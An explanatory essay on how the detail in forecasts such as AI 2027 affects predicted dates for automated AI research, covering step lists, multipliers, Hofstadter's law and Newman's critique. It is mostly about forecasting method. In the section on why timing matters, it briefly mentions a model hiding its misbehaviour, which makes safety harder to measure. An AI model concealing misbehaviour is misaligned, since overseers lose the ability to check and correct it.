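# Does the level of detail in a scenario bias forecasts of automated AI research?

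## What is being forecast, and four ways a forecast can be detailed

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work that people at AI companies now do to make AI systems better. Several groups publish forecasts of when this will happen and how fast AI will improve afterwards. Some estimate the date by dividing the work into a few large steps, estimating each step and combining the estimates. A concern with this method is that it allows no time for steps that nobody thought to list. Some kinds of detail make an event look further off or less likely, while others make it look more likely, so the effect on a forecast depends on which kind the forecaster adds or leaves out.

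### The work and what it would mean to automate it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages that repeat in a loop. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and gathering data. They run the experiments, which for a large training run means spreading the work over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. AI can automate any of this to a small or large degree, from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to a company using teams of artificial researchers for every stage.

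There is no natural point at which AI research counts as automated, so forecasters have to define one. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might surpass people. Its milestones come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and in many copies. A superhuman coder carries out experiments but need not be good at choosing them. A superhuman AI researcher is also good at choosing them.

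The same group has since defined the idea by what a company would give up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to research as a whole. Superhuman AI research begins roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A date for automated coding is therefore not a date for automated research, and a forecast could easily leave out work needed to get from one to the other.

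Takeoff is the period from AI that automates coding or research to AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work. It could be short because AI systems could improve AI software, and the more capable systems that result could improve it again. Copies of an automated researcher could also work in parallel, day and night, as long as there were chips to run them on. Chan and colleagues think that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real organisations could reduce the effect, though they find at least some speed-up plausible.

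The date and the speed both matter because laws and retraining programmes take years and would not speed up to match. Safety research may fall behind too, since a model's safety is harder to measure than its capability, and Chan and colleagues point out that a model which hides its misbehaviour makes this harder still. Automation could strengthen or weaken oversight. It frees researchers' time for checking, and AI systems leave detailed logs, but it also produces far more work to check and may leave a company with fewer people who understand its systems well enough to spot a mistake. A government with ten years between automated coding and superhuman AI could watch, debate and correct its mistakes, whereas a government with one year would mostly have to rely on what it had already prepared.

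As of December 2026, AI speeds up AI research considerably but does not run it. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which spent about 11 weeks with internal data from the AI company Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR tentatively guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*; the estimated speedup drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that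 METR found most informative. METR also wrote that AI still could not make major, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, in a passage quoted by Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. At OpenAI, agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it already has what it calls a research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lifland and colleagues now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

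### Why forecasters divide the work into steps

Ideally, forecasters would look at how long similar things took. This is called the outside view, which means going by how comparable cases turned out and ignoring the particular steps of the case at hand. But no company has ever automated its own research from end to end, so the comparable cases are all rather distant.

A forecaster can next try extending a trend. Many use METR's trend in time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon is rising, but a forecaster also has to know how high it must go. Lifland and colleagues concede that they do not know what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one would. Measurement is also getting harder as models improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model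 capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The differences between parts of the work are a better reason to forecast in steps than the lack of alternatives. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to take over running experiments before it takes over choosing them, because examples of code are plentiful and it is easier to test whether code works than whether a research idea was worth having. Speeding up only one part has limited value, because even if code took almost no time to write, researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and debate what the results meant.

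AI help also changes the pace of research while it is under way, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate two quantities. Human-only time is how long a step would take if people did all the research without help from the new AI and with fixed computing hardware. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. A step with a human-only time of two years and a steady multiplier of four would take six months. In their forecast the multiplier grows during each step, so they run a simulation instead of dividing once.

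The simulation still needs inputs, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast rests substantially on intuitive judgment. They see no way around this with so little evidence to extrapolate from. Intuition is sensitive to how a question is framed, and breaking an event into parts is one way of reframing it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that framing alone can move experts' dates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of the event stays the same. Language models drafted that report, for the research organisation RAND, and people checked it.

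### Four kinds of detail

One kind of detail is a list of work to be done. Suppose a plan has three consecutive steps of four months each, for a total of 12 months, but the work turns out to need five such steps and takes 20 months. The estimate for each listed step was correct, and the eight-month error came entirely from the two missing steps. So a longer list of work should push the forecast date later. This assumes that the steps come in sequence. If the two missing steps had run alongside the other three, the plan might have finished on time. Psychologists call replacing a general description with a list of its parts "unpacking". Unpacking a task is one proposed remedy for the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a task to take less time than it does, even when similar tasks are known to have overrun. Another is to add a catch-all item, such as "everything else", for whatever the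 list does not name.

Listing conditions that must all hold affects the probability a forecaster gives. Suppose someone thinks that automated research by the end of 2028 requires continued investment, enough chips, no government ban and models that learn to choose good experiments. If each condition has a 90% chance, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. With ten conditions at 90%, it is about 35%. Each added condition lowers the result, even though every individual number looks reasonable.

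Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one assumes that the earlier conditions have held and the outcome requires every condition. People often get one of these requirements wrong. For example, if investors keep paying, there will probably also be enough chips, so the probability of having enough chips should be higher than it would be on its own. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by multiplying the probabilities of many required stages.

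A list of alternative routes to the outcome has the opposite effect. A forecaster might put the chance of automated research by the end of 2028 at 30%, but when asked about the routes separately, give 20% to larger versions of present methods, 15% to some new training method and 10% to a surprise from a small laboratory. If only one of these can happen, the chance that one of them does is 45%. Subadditivity is the finding that the probabilities people give to the parts of an event add up to more than the probability they give to the whole. Overlap between the routes would account for only some of the gap, since if they were independent the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9), or about 39%, which is still more than 30%.

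Listing the ways an outcome could happen pushes the forecast towards that outcome. Someone who writes down all the ways automation could *fail* to arrive by 2028 should end up with a higher probability of failure, and so a lower probability of automation arriving by then.

A forecast can also include particulars that turn it into a story. For example, "AI will automate AI research by 2028" could become "after a breakthrough in the spring of 2027, a company's coding agents will start choosing their own experiments, and AI will automate AI research by 2028". The longer sentence cannot be more probable, because every future that fits it also fits the shorter one. Yet it may feel more likely, because it supplies a cause and lets the reader picture how the automation would happen. *AI 2027* contains many such particulars. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they wanted to be concrete, "even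 though this means depicting one of many possible futures". A reader can understand that caveat and still come away more convinced than the argument warrants.

A story is logically a chain of conditions. The breakthrough has to happen, then the agents have to start choosing experiments, and so on. The same four or five sentences could bias two people in opposite directions, depending on how they treat this chain. Someone who estimates a probability for each link and multiplies them will tend to get a low probability, while someone who reads the links as a narrative and makes one overall judgment will tend to get a high one.

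One item can also belong to more than one kind. "Models must learn which experiments are worth running" adds months to a forecast of how long the work will take. In a forecast of whether the work will be done by 2028, it adds a condition whose probability is multiplied with the others. Lists of work and chains of conditions push the 2028 forecast towards "no", while alternative routes and vivid particulars push it towards "yes". None of these effects is a mistake in itself. A longer list of work moves a forecast later, which makes it more accurate if it started out too early and less accurate if it started out too late.

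### Two meanings of "overconfident"

Critics who call a forecast overconfident may mean that its central date is too early or that its range of dates is too narrow, and a forecast can have either fault without the other.

The central date is usually a median, meaning the event is as likely to come before it as after it. The range is often an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance that the event comes before the interval and a 10% chance that it comes after the interval or never.

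The median year can differ from the single most likely year, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and spreads the remaining 48% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, 2027 was their most likely year and their medians were somewhat later.

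A forecast can have either fault without the other. Two forecasters might both have given a median of 12 months for the earlier plan that took 20, one with an 80% interval of 11 to 14 months and the other with an interval of eight to 24. Both medians would have been eight months too early, but only the first forecaster would have more or less ruled out what happened. A third might have said 20 months, give or take a week, and been exactly right about the centre while claiming a precision that nobody could have had.

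Dividing work into steps can make a forecast's range too narrow, even when the list of steps is complete. A project might have four six-month steps, each with a typical error of two months. If the errors are independent, a step that runs late will often be offset by one that finishes early, and the typical error for the total is √4 × 2, or four months. But if one cause, such as a shortage of chips, delays every step, the errors add up and the typical error is eight months. A forecaster who assumes independence in that case will give a range half as wide as it should be.

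A single outcome rarely settles whether a range was too narrow, because an 80% interval should miss the true value one time in five. The usual test, called calibration, is to collect many such intervals and check whether about 80% of them contained the true value. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for this test among the field's main weaknesses.

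## How AI 2027 divides AI research into steps

Two forecasts accompanied *AI 2027* when it came out in April 2025. One adds up seven consecutive gaps, the last of which is a catch-all, to estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive. The other estimates how long takeoff will last after that, in three large steps with no catch-all. Both list work that has to happen in sequence, so a missing item would make the dates too early. But the takeoff forecast also contains lists of ways AI could speed up research, and adding to one of those lists makes the dates earlier.

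### Three steps from superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the time from the superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027 in the story, to three further milestones. Their full definition of a superhuman coder requires that a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher has to meet the same standard in every part of AI research.

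AI 2027 defines a superintelligent AI researcher by the spread of talent inside a company. If the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the AI's work must be worth nine times the best researcher's. The definition of artificial superintelligence applies roughly the same test to every cognitive task, but compares the AI with whole professions instead of one company's staff.

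Each step has a human-only time, and each milestone has a progress multiplier.

| Step | Human-only time: median (80% range) | Multiplier, start to end | Median time in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), after a 15% chance of zero | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
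| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The human-only medians add up to 118 years, and the simulation shortens this to about one year by having the multiplier grow exponentially during each step. If the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*, a step with human-only time *H* takes *H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*) years. For the step from coder to researcher, that is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) ÷ 1.61, or about 0.4 years. The 15% chance that the step takes no time lowers the median to 0.3 years.

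The three medians in the last column add up to about nine months, yet the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the start. This is because a step can take only a little less time than its median but can take far more, so the total is usually longer than the sum of the medians. Lifland describes the same effect in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 AXRP podcast interview. His median dates for automated coding and for AI that matches top experts at everything were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

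The forecast does not seem too narrow overall, since its 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, but all of that width comes from the human-only times. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they did not have time to model uncertainty about the multipliers, which would have widened the range, or growth in computing hardware, which would have moved the dates earlier. They also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who expected a slower takeoff, with a median of 0.55 years from coder to researcher and a full year for the next step.

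### Where the human-only times come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the four years by considering several situations that a company with a superhuman coder might be in and making an estimate for each, not by adding up tasks.

AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that the AI coder is already a superhuman researcher, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. It gives a 25% chance that the coder only lacks practice. Human engineers would then need about two years to build new training exercises, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, and these would need no more computing power than the coding exercises did. It gives another 30% chance that the exercises need much more computing power, perhaps because teams of agents must work through large research projects. Engineers would have to make training more efficient first, which might take five years.

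In the remaining 30%, the obstacle is scientific. For instance, research may require learning from very few examples, and present methods may be unable to produce an AI that does this. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess five years here too. They think decades would be too pessimistic, because the field has got past many similar barriers. They cite the progress made in less than a decade from AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, to EfficientZero, which learns games from far less experience.

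Because these situations are alternatives, adding a fifth would raise the median estimate only if it were slower than the rest. But a company could meet several obstacles in turn, which is a weakness of treating them as alternatives. If it had to invent a new training method and then spend years making it affordable, the two five-year estimates would add up to ten years. That is the top of the 80% range, so the forecast allows for this only as an unlikely outcome.

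The 19 years come from a formula for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of the total research done so far improves AI researchers by the same factor. They suppose that a company has done ten years' worth of research when AI matches its median researcher, and needs five more to reach a superhuman AI researcher. The total has then grown from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The gap from there to a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, from 15 to about 34, which is another 19 years' worth. The result is very sensitive to the initial guess of five years, since a guess of ten would give 60 instead of 19.

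For superintelligence, AI 2027 extends the formula by about one and a half more jumps of the same size. Most of that is for getting further ahead of the whole field of AI research. Only about half a jump is for mastering every other kind of cognitive work, because skill at AI research is expected to carry over. That half jump is probably the coarsest item in the forecast, since it groups together every profession outside AI research. But it has little effect on the median date, because by then research is running hundreds of times faster than people could do it.

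### Choosing experiments and carrying them out

To estimate the multipliers, Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. Choosing them includes having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results. Carrying them out means writing the code, running it and watching for problems. They guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster.

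AI 2027 estimates a fivefold speedup by multiplying several effects. A company now divides its chips between teams, partly because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. With fast coding, it could give all of them to the most valuable project, which might make research 1.5 to 3 times faster. Researchers could also find ways to run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times), waste less computing power on bugs and failed runs (1.2 to 2), and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). But copies of one AI would share its blind spots (0.8 to 1). The product is about 5.8, which AI 2027 lowers to 5. It adds that there may be "other bottlenecks we are unaware of" and overlooked benefits, but gives no number for either.

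Each added benefit multiplies the estimated speed of research, so a longer list of benefits shortens the forecast takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland made a similar list for the superhuman AI researcher and got a multiplier of 417, which they decided felt too high. They used 25 instead, based on two estimates that relied on asking AI researchers broader questions.

One of these estimates begins with a company whose staff all work 30 times faster. The company has no extra chips, so each hour of thought comes with a thirtieth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate from informal polls that this would cut progress per hour of thought to 22% of normal, leaving a speedup of about 7. They multiply by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, and by roughly 0.5 for the loss of diversity, which gives a total speedup of 26. The other estimate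 starts from interviews with five current and former employees of AI companies and comes to 24.

If the forecasters had kept 417 instead of choosing 25, and still assumed that the superintelligent AI researcher would be ten times faster again, AI would go from superhuman coder to superintelligent researcher in about ten weeks instead of about eight months. This calculation uses the formula above with the median human-only times. In this case, the forecasters noticed that a detailed list had given an implausible answer, and their correction made the forecast later. The multiplier of 5 still rests on the same kind of list, which they acknowledge is a reason to think it is too high.

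The last two multipliers are cruder. In a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the median answer implied that the best researchers' judgment about experiments is worth 3.25 times the median researcher's. Squaring this gives about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A further rough factor of eight raises it to 2,000.

### Seven gaps before the superhuman coder

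The forecast of when the superhuman coder will arrive is closer to an ordinary project plan. *Timelines Forecast*, by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) with FutureSearch, uses two methods. One extends METR's trend in time horizon. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had compared AI agents with human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic first estimate from the trend when AI will score about as well as the best person could in eight hours, and get 2026. They then list what would still separate such an AI from a superhuman coder.

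METR's researchers named four such gaps when they introduced the test. Lifland and Jurkovic added two more and a catch-all. The figures below are medians in months.

| Gap | What the AI must also do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work with files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
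| Feedback loops | Manage with a vague goal and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 copies per engineer, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Overcome "unknown unknowns" | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
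| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |
| **Share of "other gaps"** | | **13%** | **9%** | **20%** |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the gaps must be crossed in order and their lengths add up. Each length is measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Unlike the human-only times in the takeoff forecast, these lengths assume that the amount of computing hardware keeps growing. The simulation then shortens them, because AI speeds up research more and more as it crosses the gaps.

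Separating the gaps lets forecasters bring evidence to each one. For engineering complexity, Lifland reasons that the larger codebases amount to about two doublings in difficulty at three months each. He then halves the six months because nothing else about the tasks is getting harder. For feedback loops, Jurkovic compares METR's tidy and messy tasks and finds that AI's performance on the messy ones trails by seven to 15 months. FutureSearch's forecasters are more worried about this gap. They point out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores about ten times as often as human experts did, and that much real work has no score.

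The figures for unknown unknowns have much less support. Lifland and Jurkovic give no reasons for theirs, and FutureSearch's reasons repeat its text on feedback loops word for word, which looks like a copying mistake. It may be impossible to argue in detail for an estimate of work that nobody has identified, but without any argument it's hard to tell whether the allowance is big enough. The allowance adds about 15% to the gaps that Lifland names, 10% to Jurkovic's and 25% to FutureSearch's.

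These percentages are rough because a sum of medians only approximates the total. Lifland's 80% range for the catch-all is 1 to 30 months. He models it as a lognormal distribution, whose long tail of high values raises the average to about 13 months, though the median is 5.5. Most of the other gaps have similar tails. In the simulation, the gaps are also correlated, so if one is large, the others probably are too, which makes very long totals more likely.

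This method gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After considering the other method and factors outside both models, such as politics and the economy, they settled on 2030, 2028 and 2033. All three are later than March 2027, the date in the story. Lifland told AXRP that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that changing it later would have meant a lot of rewriting. The medians, rather than the plot of *AI 2027*, are therefore the right dates to use in judging whether the forecasters were too early.

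Lifland allowed for unknown unknowns twice. His list already included 5.5 months for them, and he then added over a year by instinct. He gives this as the reason his overall median was 2030 when the simulation's was December 2028, in *AI Futures Model* (2025), which AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published that December to replace both forecasts. By the end of 2025 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth than the simulation's date. However, the group now expects even the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and if that is right, the extra time made his forecast worse.

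### How the successor divides the work

The new model has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it automates research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, it improves itself without needing human researchers. The AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, dropping the requirement that the AI be 30 times faster and more numerous than a company's engineers. The group also added a milestone before superintelligence, for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

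The new model no longer includes the seven gaps. Forecasters instead choose the time horizon at which AI could replace a company's coders, and the model calculates when AI will reach it. That time horizon must account for every difference between a coding test and a real job, including differences nobody has thought of. In April 2025 Lifland had given more weight to the seven gaps, because he thought modeling them openly was more useful than raising the required time horizon to allow for them. He still adds time for the model's unknown mistakes and for possible data shortages, which were his main reasons for moving his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032.

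The model also no longer has separate human-only times, and it uses the same equations for all three stages. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. Together they make up research effort, which improves AI software, and better software improves research taste.

Lifland told AXRP that the speed of the last stage depends mainly on two numbers, *m* and *β*. Making software ten times more efficient improves research taste enough to multiply research effort by 10^*m*. To get that tenfold gain, the accumulated stock of research has to grow by a factor of 10^*β*. If *m* is greater than *β*, better taste alone is enough to make progress faster and faster. With Lifland's median settings, better taste alone is not enough, and each doubling of the progress multiplier would take 20% longer than the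 one before. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In the April forecast, by contrast, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before.

The new model is therefore coarser about skills but more detailed about how research works. For example, it now includes computing power for experiments as a separate input. When the group switched models, its median forecast for full coding automation shifted to a date three to five years later. The main cause was a change in the estimate of how much AI helps with research before that point, so the biggest error the group found was in the model's workings rather than its list of steps.

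### Why the authors use so few steps

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), the software engineer Steve Newman argued that a few activities AI could not speed up would hold back all the others. The replies, which he collected in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), include the fullest defence of the coarse milestones.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who did not work on *AI 2027*, replied that a milestone refers to "the weakest bottlenecking capability". If an AI beat every human at 99 research tasks but could not do a hundredth task that the work required, it would not yet be a superhuman AI researcher. Newman took the comments by Kokotajlo and Lifland to support this reading, under which a milestone includes every necessary skill, even those nobody has written down.

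The forecaster still has to estimate how long the slowest skill will take. Newman accepted Greenblatt's reading and withdrew his claim that slow activities would limit research after each milestone. But he added that he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach. Under this definition, any work the forecaster forgets affects the estimates of the human-only times rather than the multipliers.

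Lifland thinks this matters less than it seems to, because he expects the necessary skills to arrive at around the same time. Projects lasting months often have vague goals, and their intermediate steps may be harder to check than short coding tasks. An AI that could handle such projects would have learned to plan, notice mistakes and change course, and those abilities should carry over to other research. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't rely on this argument completely, since they give only a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher.

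Lifland also says that research taste does not belong to any one task on a list. If an AI chose experiments that were twice as informative, research could go twice as fast even if every experiment took as long as before. A forecaster who estimated AI's speedup of each task separately could miss this gain.

Early in the project, he had tried the detailed approach of thinking through the subtasks of AI research, but he did not find it "a great use of time compared to thinking at a higher level". He acknowledged that he might have done it badly or underrated its value. This is one forecaster's impression, and he doesn't say whether the exercise made his estimates longer or shorter.

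The list's scope is also a little loose. In the comments on Newman's post, Lifland wrote that the milestones should cover everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies do to make AI better at AI research. He was inclined to leave out work that other people do, mainly data collection, and said he had not put much effort into deciding exactly what to include. According to another reply, projects' tendency to overrun does apply to the human-only times, but those times are already quite long.

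## The case that short lists of steps give dates that are too early

Most of the replies to Newman were about activities that AI could not speed up, but *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* also makes a simpler argument. The AI 2027 forecasters reduced an extremely complex project, building superintelligence, to a handful of milestones. People rarely foresee every difficulty in a complex project, so on average such projects take longer than expected. If this argument is right, a more complete list of the work to be done would move the forecast later.

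Newman appeals to Hofstadter's law, which says that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. The joke's point is that even people who add a margin because they know plans overrun tend to add too little. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced the law in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) while discussing computer chess. People had expected a program to become world champion within ten years, and ten years later the goal still seemed more than ten years away.

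### What the milestones leave out

Newman thinks an AI company does much besides choosing and running experiments. Its staff also collect and clean data, design tests, look after training runs, check models for safety and try them out informally. He expects the list to grow, because training an AI in law or business planning may require its own way of producing data and judging answers, probably with help from experts in that field. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. Newman has never worked at an AI company, though, and he says his list is probably far from complete.

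He also worries that researchers may be measuring AI on the things it does best. Most of the tests behind the forecast are tidy software tasks that a computer can grade, and such tasks are probably also easy to train on. A model could then do very well on the tests and still be unable to do the real work because of obstacles that nobody has described.

These are reasons to think that the central date is too early. Separately, Newman thinks the forecast deserves less confidence because it combines many guesses, most of which depend on earlier ones. He does not criticize the forecasters' care, and says he could not have built as good a model himself.

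### Earlier versions of the worry

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained of a "first-step fallacy" in AI, the assumption that an early success is the first in a series of steps that ends at the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the complaint in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). He compared this assumption to climbing a hill and concluding that anyone who kept going would reach the sky.

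Dreyfus's claim is stronger than Newman's. He doubted that AI researchers were on a path to human-level AI at all, whereas Newman assumes they are and thinks forecasters underestimate how far they have to go. AI's progress since 2012 counts heavily against Dreyfus. Its implications for Newman are less clear, because forecasters could still be underestimating the remaining distance even if researchers are on the right path.

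In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. Several of the dates had already passed, so predicting AI too early is an old problem. But this doesn't show that the predictions were early because people forgot some of the work. Many of the predictors may never have made a list of steps, and a date about 20 years away is convenient to give.

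### Why some work never gets onto a list

*A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, published in late 2025 on Newman's blog Second Thoughts, gives two reasons why a careful forecaster could miss so much. The first is that people notice what AI is doing more readily than what it isn't. The second is that skills people use a little at a time throughout the working day are easy to overlook. Nobody writes these skills on a to-do list, and many have no common name.

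A short list of steps can leave out what an engineer learns along the way. Someone who finishes one part of a large program also understands the problem slightly better and may have found a useful way to test that kind of code. After twenty small lessons like this from different parts of the project, the engineer might rethink the whole approach. If a company gave each part to a separate AI agent and discarded the agent's memory afterwards, the agents would finish every item on the list but never rethink the approach.

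Large projects also produce far more information than anyone can keep in mind, so people have to pick out what matters for the task at hand. They have to notice where the team keeps getting stuck and change how it works. Newman gives an example from outside software: radiologists spend less time analysing images than doing other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues, even though image analysis sounds like the whole job.

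Newman has led software projects of very different sizes. In 2005 he and two friends built Writely, which later became Google Docs, in about four months, or about one person-year of work. Some of the work was hard, and Newman had to figure out how several people could edit a document at once. But the three of them could keep the whole system in their heads, and they dealt with problems as they came up.

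Scalyr, which he founded in 2011, took about 100 person-years. Dozens of engineers spent a decade building a system that searched huge volumes of computer logs for the causes of faults. It ran on thousands of servers, so engineers couldn't keep up by fixing faults one at a time and had to look for single changes that would remove a whole category of faults. Partway through, the largest customer left. After months of discussion, the company decided that a minor detail of the original plan was its real advantage, and spent several years rebuilding around it. A list of tasks drawn up in 2011 could hardly have included this work, because nobody yet knew the company would need it.

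Newman says he could not have run Scalyr with the skills he had in 2005, and that some of his habits from Writely would have got in the way. He is arguing against the idea that an AI that can plan, notice mistakes and correct them over a month could do the same over any length of time. Lifland holds a fairly similar view, that the necessary skills will arrive at around the same time. Newman's evidence is a single career, his own, and he learned on the job. An AI might learn some of these skills in training instead, although there are few complete records of 100-person-year projects to train it on.

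If Newman is right, a longer list of tasks would help only a little, because much of the missing work is in the connections between tasks. He therefore bases his estimate on the size of whole projects. He argues that AI will not have automated software engineering until it can lead projects of at least 100 person-years. When he wrote, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours, and METR had found that the length of such tasks was doubling every seven months. Getting from two hours to 100 person-years takes about 16 doublings, which at that rate would end in early 2035. A four-month doubling time, for which METR had preliminary evidence, would move the date to the early 2030s. Newman adds a few years for AI to become reliable, and concludes that OpenAI would need a major breakthrough to reach its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028.

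Newman's dates depend heavily on the choice of 100 person-years. A language-model researcher who commented on the Second Thoughts essay wrote that the average project in the field lasts three or four months and that even major ones rarely take more than nine. The commenter also considered AI research unusually easy to automate compared with software engineering as a whole, and expected that by 2028 AI would handle projects that would occupy two or three people for three to six months, or at most 1.5 person-years. If one person-year were enough, AI would need only about ten doublings, which would end in early 2029 on the four-month trend. METR's more recent estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before also makes Newman's dates look late.

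Some evidence supports the larger figure. Newman quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, on how the later stages of training have changed. Around the launch of ChatGPT, they consisted of two or three separate steps. Now teams merge and cut apart many partly trained models, and Lambert spends much of his time predicting what will delay the project next. A list of research tasks would probably miss this kind of work. The individual projects may be short, as the commenter says, but somebody still has to fit them together.

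### How the forecasters replied

Newman collected the replies about Hofstadter's law in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* without saying who wrote each one. In one reply, an AI 2027 author equates the law with the planning fallacy and grants that if the forecasts come from something like planning, "we probably have a bias we need to correct for". This author is almost certainly Kokotajlo, because Newman mentions comments from only two AI 2027 authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland, and Lifland wrote another reply on the same point.

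Kokotajlo had already made a similar admission in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written conversation with the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil. He said he had fallen for the planning fallacy by assuming that at least one company would eagerly take the fastest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. He thought correcting this would make his dates a few years later.

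In the comments on that conversation, Kokotajlo accepted that the law applied fully to the reasoning behind his very shortest forecasts, which was that companies had the ingredients for AGI and only needed to assemble them. He thought doubling or tripling such an estimate was the right correction, and that multiplying it by ten would be too much. But he did not think the law applied to extending a trend, which involves no plan, and Newman agreed. The distinction makes sense because a trend already includes the time engineers lost to unforeseen problems, while an estimate made by imagining the remaining tasks may leave out such delays. AI 2027 uses both methods, so the objection applies to some of its numbers much more than to others.

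Another reply came close to recommending the opposite correction. Its writer had put little weight on Hofstadter's law because relying on it in the past would have made his forecasts worse. His median date for AGI had been about 2060 three years earlier and was now about 2031. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows that these are Lifland's figures. It gives his median as 2060 in 2021. He had moved it to 2050 by July 2022, after badly underestimating progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and it was 2031 in April 2025.

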